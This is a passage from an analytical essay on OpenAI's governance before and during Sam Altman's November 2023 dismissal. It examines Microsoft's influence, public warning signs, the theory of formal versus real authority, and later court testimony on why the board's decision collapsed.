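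Readers had reason to check Musk's claims carefully because of his grudge, but the grudge did not make them false. The history also mattered apart from those claims, because from March 2023 anyone could read that OpenAI's founders had already fought over who should run it. The emails about that fight came out later, in litigation.

Semafor also reported, citing tax documents, that Altman added the title of president in 2018. Nobody seems to have followed this up. The 2016 bylaws made the president the nonprofit's chief executive, so a reader who compared the two would have seen that the board's power to dismiss officers applied directly to Altman, at least in 2018.

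### Microsoft at the Senate hearing

Altman opened his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 by calling OpenAI "an unusual company" that was "governed by a nonprofit", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). The senators had spoken before him, and none had discussed in their opening remarks how OpenAI governed itself. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Josh Hawley asked whether the technology would serve the American people or "the power of the few". Dick Durbin doubted that Congress was built to keep up with it.

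Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, was also a witness and did raise the subject. GeekWire reported that he described OpenAI as "largely beholden to Microsoft" seven years after its founding. His argument ran roughly like this:

1. OpenAI had started out with a promise to benefit humanity.
2. It had come to depend on Microsoft, which was using AI to compete with Google in search.
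3. The contest had pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and pay less attention to safety.
4. So "humanity has taken a backseat".

This argument doesn't depend on Microsoft having a vote, because a board with full legal control of a company can still approve one commercial deal after another when the company needs the money. Everything Marcus said could therefore be true even if, as Altman stated, a nonprofit governed OpenAI. To answer Marcus, OpenAI would have needed an example of the board turning down something Microsoft wanted.

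Marcus's evidence was also incomplete. A race between search engines shows that Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology to compete hard, but not that OpenAI's directors would have chosen differently if free of Microsoft, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT itself.

Later in the hearing Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train the most advanced models, and concluded that "there needs to be incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". He meant scrutiny by regulators, as he usually did when he discussed supervision that year.

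Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also answered Musk in a CNBC interview, which GeekWire excerpted in its report on the hearing. He called the claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI "factually not correct". He said OpenAI was "controlled by a nonprofit board" and that Microsoft had "a noncontrolling interest" and a commercial partnership.

Six months before the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the public that OpenAI's board was in charge. He had a reason to say so, since any suggestion that Microsoft controlled OpenAI could attract competition regulators. Still, it was an unusually clear statement from the investor with the most to lose.

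### The German competition authority's finding

The most careful outside assessment came from Germany's competition authority, which had examined whether Microsoft should have notified the authority of its investments in OpenAI. It published a summary of the inquiry on 15 November 2023, two days before the dismissal. Bundeskartellamt (2023) dates the decision to 23 September.

Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* considers whether the link between the companies counted as a "concentration". This requires control under European Union merger rules, but only "material competitive influence" under German law. The Bundeskartellamt assumed that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI as early as 2019, or in 2021 at the latest.

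The second question was whether the investments were large enough, and OpenAI's business in Germany substantial enough, to require notification. The authority found that OpenAI's German activities were not substantial until 2023. Microsoft already had its influence by then, so it would have had to notify only if the link had grown stronger. The authority looked at how the contracts had developed and did not find that the link had strengthened. Microsoft therefore had nothing to notify, though the authority said it would look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

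Each side of the argument about Microsoft was partly right on this evidence. The authority had not found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, which supported Altman and Nadella. But Altman's description of OpenAI as an independent company was too simple if Microsoft had been able for at least two years to affect how it competed. Musk was right that Microsoft had influence, but he had tweeted as though the January 2023 investment had changed everything, while the authority traced the influence to earlier deals.

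The inquiry was about competition between businesses. A company can influence a partner's products and prices without the power to choose that partner's chief executive, so no one could infer from the finding whether Microsoft could protect Altman or reverse his dismissal.

### Who would have the models

The LessWrong post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* presents Microsoft receiving what OpenAI made as a greater concern than Microsoft giving OpenAI orders. It probably dates from autumn 2023, because it has an update linking to a Microsoft article of 26 October and does not mention the dismissal.

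The argument starts from OpenAI's statement that its licences to Microsoft did not cover AGI. The author tentatively inferred that OpenAI had to share its models until it reached AGI. But a model might cause a catastrophe well before it met OpenAI's definition of AGI. If OpenAI built such a model and decided to hold it back, Microsoft might already have a copy. Microsoft would then decide whether to release it, however cautious OpenAI's board was.

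The post also noted that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which could make it harder for OpenAI to refuse to share a dangerous system. According to the post, though, this hardly mattered if the contract already required sharing.

This weakened the board as a safeguard in a way Altman's critics had mostly missed. If the directors dismissed a chief executive for being reckless with a powerful model, they could put someone more careful in charge of OpenAI, but they could not take back a copy that Microsoft was entitled to keep.

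The contracts were private, and commenters disagreed about them. One thought Microsoft had no control but received OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, then added, "But I'm not sure." Another expected Microsoft's rights to end once OpenAI had paid it enough money. The author later doubted that Microsoft had full, immediate access to OpenAI's models, because its Bing chatbot had launched without the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback.

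An unsourced comment on the Bing launch offers weak evidence against Musk's charge that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The commenter claimed that OpenAI advised Microsoft not to release the chatbot so early, and that Microsoft went ahead partly because it resented OpenAI for upstaging it with ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI had released a major product at a time that annoyed its largest investor, which does not fit well with Microsoft being in control. Microsoft had also ignored OpenAI's advice, so neither company seems to have been able to stop the other.

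The author wondered why the partnership got so little attention and suggested that people worried about AI safety watched OpenAI more closely because it was better at making powerful models. Another forum member replied that people there had been discussing it for years. Both could be right, since the discussion was about who would have access to the models and hardly touched on who could replace OpenAI's chief executive.

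### Did anyone discuss removing the chief executive?

The table groups the main commentators by what they thought of the board's control.

| Position | Who took it, and when |
|---|---|
| The board's control was real | Altman (March 2023); Nadella (May 2023); Irpan, who broadly trusted OpenAI but had questions (March 2019) |
| Money or Microsoft would decide | The Slashdot reader (February 2020); Musk (February 2023); Marcus (May 2023) |
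| The structure was odd, with little examination of the board | Nonprofit Quarterly (March 2019); The Next Web (February 2020); Semafor (March 2023) |

In the remarks quoted here, nobody raised the possibility of the board dismissing Altman. Semafor's story of the founders refusing to let Musk take over came closest, but it was about appointing a leader rather than removing one.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, keeps a long list of articles about Altman. No headline on it from before the crisis mentions the board removing him, but headlines are a poor guide to what articles contain. For example, a June 2023 Fast Company article on the list includes Altman's own statement that the board could fire him.

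This section draws on a small sample of journalism, blog and forum posts, official statements and one Senate hearing. The sample includes no prediction markets and no comparisons of OpenAI's board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the rival company Anthropic announced in September 2023. Someone may have forecast a dismissal in such sources, but if so, the forecast did not appear in the better-known arguments about OpenAI.

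Each side's worries help explain the silence. The critics expected the board to be too weak to resist investors, so they had little reason to imagine it firing a successful chief executive. The defenders wanted the board to restrain investors, and they tended to talk about OpenAI as a single actor, with Altman and the directors on the same side. That was easy to believe because Altman was a director himself.

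Musk's charge that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI implied that the board could not remove a chief executive whom Microsoft wanted to keep. Nadella's answer implied that the directors could do so even if Microsoft objected. A dismissal would test who was right, but the argument in 2023 stayed on ownership and board seats.

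## Legal power, practical power and the warning signs

In 2023, OpenAI's defenders pointed to the board's legal rights, while its critics pointed to Microsoft's money. Both sides could be right, because someone can have the right to make a decision without being able to make it last. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". The hierarchies Aghion and Tirole have in mind include a board of directors and its management.

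### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior can always overrule the subordinate. If she has learned enough, she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves whatever he recommends, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and their interests overlap enough that his favourite benefits her somewhat. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

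If the superior learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*, the subordinate gets his way with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a part-time board understands 20 percent of the decisions in front of it and the chief executive understands 90 percent. If he gets his way whenever he understands a decision and the board doesn't, he does so in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases, although the board could lawfully overrule him in all of them.

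OpenAI met some of the conditions that strengthen a subordinate in this model. Superiors with too much to do learn less about each decision, and OpenAI's outside directors were unpaid and had other jobs. Superiors also find it harder to intervene when several of them have to agree. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may tell her less, because she could use the information to overrule him. A chief executive at odds with the board therefore has a reason to withhold information from it.

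This explains why a board might never dismiss anyone, but not why a dismissal might fail. Nobody needs to quit in the basic model, because no decision leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole say that quitting becomes relevant when the superior's preferred choice would leave the subordinate much worse off. They also quote Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which is more useful here. For Simon, a boss has authority over a worker only if the worker lets the boss's choices determine his actions, and workers usually accept this only within a certain range, their "area of acceptance". Dismissing Altman was evidently outside that range for most of OpenAI's staff.

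A board can thus lose real authority if it knows too little to make a decision, or if the people it depends on won't accept the decision after it is made.

### What a lasting dismissal needs

Before they vote, directors need a reason and a majority. After the vote somebody has to run the company, starting that day, and there has to be a company left to run. At OpenAI, that took researchers and engineers, and a great deal of money and computing power. All these people and suppliers could refuse to cooperate, so the board also had to persuade them. That gives six conditions:

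1. Information good enough to justify the decision and to defend it later.
2. Enough votes.
3. A successor who takes the job and supports the decision.
4. Staff who stay.
5. Money and computing that continue.
6. A public explanation that the people whose cooperation the board needs find convincing.

Only the second condition is mainly a matter of law. The last four also depend on one another, so a board that fails to meet one will probably fail to meet others. Staff are more likely to leave if the explanation is poor or if another company offers them the same work, and an explanation is less convincing if the new chief executive doesn't seem to believe it.

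### What the public could see

The table shows the main warning signs that were public before 17 November 2023. "Passive board" means one that would probably never dismiss Altman.

| Sign | Where and when it was public | Who remarked on it then | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on Microsoft's money and cloud | Microsoft's investments, 2019 to January 2023; a LessWrong post, probably autumn 2023 | Musk (February 2023), Marcus (May 2023), the Bundeskartellamt (15 November 2023) | A dismissal could fail |
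| Employees' stakes and the planned share sale | OpenAI's post, March 2019; the Wall Street Journal, 26 September 2023 | The press, as news about OpenAI's valuation | A dismissal could fail |
| Altman's prominence | Senate hearing, May 2023; OpenAI's developer conference, 6 November 2023 | Emily Chang (June 2023) | A passive board or a failed dismissal |
| Unfilled board seats | OpenAI's website, by late July 2023 | No known comment on the seats staying empty | A passive board |
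| Outside directors with little experience of large companies | OpenAI's announcements and the directors' public profiles, by 2021 | No known comment | Neither in particular |
| No published succession plan | Visible only as an absence | No known comment | Neither in particular |

"No known comment" is weak evidence that nobody noticed, since someone may well have raised these points in a newsletter or a private conversation.

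Microsoft's role was the best documented of these signs, but Musk, Marcus and the German competition authority were discussing products, safety and competition. None of them asked what Microsoft might do if the board dismissed a chief executive Microsoft liked.

The share sale gave employees a reason to care about the company's short-term stability. Many had stakes they could not easily sell, and the sale was a chance to turn some of these into cash. A crisis that scared off the buyers could cost them a lot within weeks.

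Altman was OpenAI's public face. He spoke for it in the Senate and gave the keynote at its developer conference eleven days before his dismissal. Aspan (2023) illustrated *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* with a photograph of Satya Nadella speaking there while Altman looks on. Chang was remarking on this prominence when she told Altman in June that he had an incredible amount of power. Fame is a poor measure of staff loyalty, though, and there was little public evidence of whether OpenAI's employees were loyal to Altman, to their colleagues or to the work.

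The last two signs in the table are weaker. None of the three outside directors had managed a company worth anything like $80 billion, but few people have, and their inexperience is better evidence of how skilfully they would act than of whether they would act at all. Private companies seldom publish succession plans, so outsiders could infer almost nothing from the lack of a published one.

No one could judge the board's explanation in advance, but there was one public sign that the board might not be passive. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, so readers could see that at least one director was willing to embarrass the company. Ilya Sutskever, asked about the article under oath two years later, said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director.

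### Testing the signs for hindsight

Each sign in the table is best judged by how much it should have changed the expectations of someone who didn't know the dismissal would fail. Many start-ups have a celebrated founder, a dominant cloud supplier and employees waiting to sell shares. Most of them do not go through anything like OpenAI's five days, so these features cannot have been strong evidence that OpenAI would.

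The signs also bore on two different questions, whether the board would dismiss Altman and whether a dismissal would last. Suppose that a reader in October 2023 saw a 5 percent chance of a dismissal within the next year, and thought that a dismissal would have a 40 percent chance of failing. The chance of a failed dismissal was then

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or 2 percent. Now suppose that the reader thought hard about Microsoft and the share sale and doubled the second figure to 80 percent. The result would be 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could have read the signs about staff and money perfectly and still have expected Altman to keep his job.

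Most public signs suggested that the board was passive. After Will Hurd left in July, the outside directors could no longer dismiss Altman without an executive's vote, so anyone who counted the votes would have concluded that his job was more secure than before.

Sutskever drew the opposite conclusion. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of rapid departures created that majority. The outside directors now needed an executive's vote, and he was willing to give it. Removing Altman depended on the remaining directors' loyalties, which were much harder for the public to judge than the number of seats.

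### What only insiders knew

Almost all the facts that made a dismissal likely were private. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management in September 2022 and apparently shared it with him. Her complaints included "constant panic" that led to chaos, and staff having to change priorities all the time. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had been discussing Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time" (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

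There was also conflict over who should sit on the board. Brockman testified at trial that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least having him sit out some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT (WIRED, *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*). He had also supported removing Toner, though he gave no reason. Sutskever, who later voted with Toner to dismiss Altman, said in his deposition that he too had at one point expressed support for removing her or asking her to leave.

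Three weeks after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that Toner and Altman had clashed often since she joined in 2021, citing a Wall Street Journal article based on anonymous sources. Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

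A reader who knew all this in October 2023 would have put the chance of a dismissal far above 5 percent. But the public knew little about the board beyond the names of its six members, so it would be unfair to blame outsiders for failing to predict the dismissal. They had better grounds for questioning whether a dismissal would last.

### How the dismissal came apart

The outside directors ended up better informed than their position suggested. Toner testified that management routinely did not tell the directors about major developments, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). But by November the outside directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, with screenshots mostly from Murati. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the superiors had become informed because two subordinates went around the chief executive.

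This information persuaded four directors but was harder to defend in public. Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not checked several episodes with the people involved because it "didn't occur" to him, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

The directors also had the votes to dismiss Altman. Field reports that D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Field mentions no earlier document removing Altman and Brockman as directors, which the 2016 bylaws would have required. This possible flaw had no known effect, because Altman did not challenge the dismissal in court. He and his supporters pressured the directors instead.

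#### The successor

The third condition failed almost at once. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati was central to legitimizing the decision because her complaints had helped bring it about, but she was unwilling to tell her team so.

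Murati's texts support the view that she quickly turned against the dismissal, whatever her reasons. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". On Monday she was the first to sign the employees' letter, and she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

Murati gave her side in a June 2026 interview, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), with Chang, the journalist who had asked Altman three years earlier why anyone should trust him. Murati says that she gave the board feedback when it asked, and that she stands by it. She accepted the directors' offer of the interim job, then realised that their decision to remove Altman could be catastrophic for the company. In hindsight, she says, she would have paused to understand the plan for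 the transition, but "there wasn't any transition plan", and the directors had given little thought to transparency or to winning the team's support. She thought OpenAI would quite likely have "imploded" if she had not acted.

Murati has an interest in this account because it presents her awkward change of sides as a rescue, and Toner has an interest in blaming Murati for a failure that was partly the board's. But they agree on the important point, that the directors appointed a successor without making sure she would defend the decision.

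#### The explanation

OpenAI gave no example in its announcement of how Altman had failed to be candid. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reports that over the weekend the company told employees the dismissal was not about malfeasance or its "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and blamed a breakdown in communications. For employees, this ruled out most of the reasons that might have justified such a drastic step.

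On Sunday the board issued a stronger statement, which Field quotes. In it, the board said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This was a serious charge, since supervision was central to the role of the nonprofit's directors, but again they gave no examples. Murati refused to sign what seems to have been this statement, and testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

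The directors may have found it hard to be specific because much of their evidence came from Murati and Sutskever. They could hardly publish Murati's complaints while she was declining to stand behind them. That is an inference, but it fits Toner's frustration with her. If it is right, Murati's refusal partly explains why both the board's choice of her as successor and its explanation for the removal failed.

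Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent, which did not help to calm them. Her position had some basis in charity law, since the directors' duty was to the mission. But by her account in Fortune's December article, an OpenAI lawyer told her that the decision to remove Altman might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately.

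#### The staff and Microsoft

Sutskever, whose vote made the dismissal possible, had badly misjudged how the staff would react. He said in his deposition that he had not expected them to cheer, but had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". Three days after the dismissal, nearly all of them were threatening to leave.

Those who signed the letter had a financial reason to do so. Sutskever's stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025 and $7 billion by the following May, according to CTech. He denied having worried about losing it when he changed his mind, and told the court, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Nobody can say how much the share sale mattered to the hundreds of others who signed. In the letter, they objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and to the board's decision to replace Murati within two days. People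 rarely cite their own shares in a petition, so the wording does not rule out a financial motive, but the board could have tried to answer the complaint about process.

Microsoft made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to leave. California Insider reports that, according to court documents, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a new company by 18 November, the day after the dismissal and two days before the employees' letter. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Employees could therefore threaten to resign without giving up their work, their colleagues or, probably, their access to computers.

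In that testimony, Nadella did not describe any threat to cut off OpenAI's computing power or money. He said he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, so cutting off the computing power would have damaged Microsoft's own products. Offering jobs to OpenAI's staff was a better way to apply pressure, because Microsoft could hope to keep the people and the technology even if OpenAI collapsed.

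In *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, Mathews (2023) judged that the venture capital firms, which lobbied for Altman's return, had little leverage, and that Microsoft had more because OpenAI relied on it to operate. Mathews reviewed investment materials from earlier that year and found no apparent equivalent of a "key man" clause, which typically gives investors certain rights if a named person leaves.

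### Was the power empty, or did the directors use it badly?

Many observers concluded that the board had never had much real power. Toby Ord said the directors "couldn't fire him". The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Aspan quotes, accepted that the board had all the governance rights and could legally keep running OpenAI forever. But he asked, if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

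Jeremy Kahn of Fortune placed more emphasis on Microsoft's influence. In a passage that Mathews quotes, he argued that by relying on one company for most of its cash and computing, OpenAI was "essentially handing control to Microsoft", even though no document gave Microsoft control. He added that if the board asked Altman back and resigned, it would prove the structure had failed.

Levine's argument is the stronger of the two because the staff nearly did leave, which would have left the board in control of very little. But it does not explain why they wanted to leave, or whether the directors could have done anything about it. Kahn's test is weak because Altman's return does not show which explanation is right. The board would also have had to ask him back if it had bungled a dismissal that a better board could have carried through. The directors also dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft,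 which they are unlikely to have done if Microsoft had controlled them in any ordinary sense.

The governance experts in MacLellan's article mostly blamed how the directors had acted. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, thought they might have made the right decision but undermined their goals by executing it poorly. Announcing it on a Friday afternoon left no time for conversations that might have reassured staff. Evan Epstein, who teaches law at UC Law San Francisco, was struck that neither the board's chairman nor the investors had known. Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 boards, said companies do better with larger boards and a wider range of experience. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, by contrast, looked beyond the execution. He found the nonprofit structure sensible but wondered if the pressure to make money was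 too great.

These experts spoke on 20 November, before the outcome was known and without inside evidence. The later testimony mostly supports them. Murati said there was no transition plan. Sutskever said the process "was rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. Nadella called the affair "amateur city", but he had opposed the dismissal, so his opinion deserves less weight than Sutskever's admission about his own side.

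But better preparation might not have been enough. Although Murati had criticised Altman, she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive. A more careful board might have discovered this in time, and would then have needed a different successor or might have decided not to remove him. Microsoft would probably still have wanted to keep Altman and his colleagues together. A fuller explanation could have divided the staff, but nobody knows how many would have stayed.

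Keeping the dismissal secret also made it harder to prepare for. Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. Telling Microsoft, sounding out senior staff or looking openly for a successor would have made a leak more likely. Secrecy protected the vote but left the directors with few allies afterwards. They could still have prepared privately, for example by writing a detailed explanation and getting a firm commitment from whoever was to take over.

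The evidence therefore favours the view that the directors had real power and used it badly, but the power was fragile and would have been hard to use well. Calling it "empty" is also too strong because Altman and Nadella could not simply reverse the dismissal, and spent the weekend trying to get the directors to agree to terms. In one of his texts to Murati, Altman offered to "just walk away" if that would help. Microsoft suggested 14 people for the new board, according to Lopatto (2026), but only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined, months later. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his board seat in the settlement, while Altman and Brockman returned to the company without theirs.
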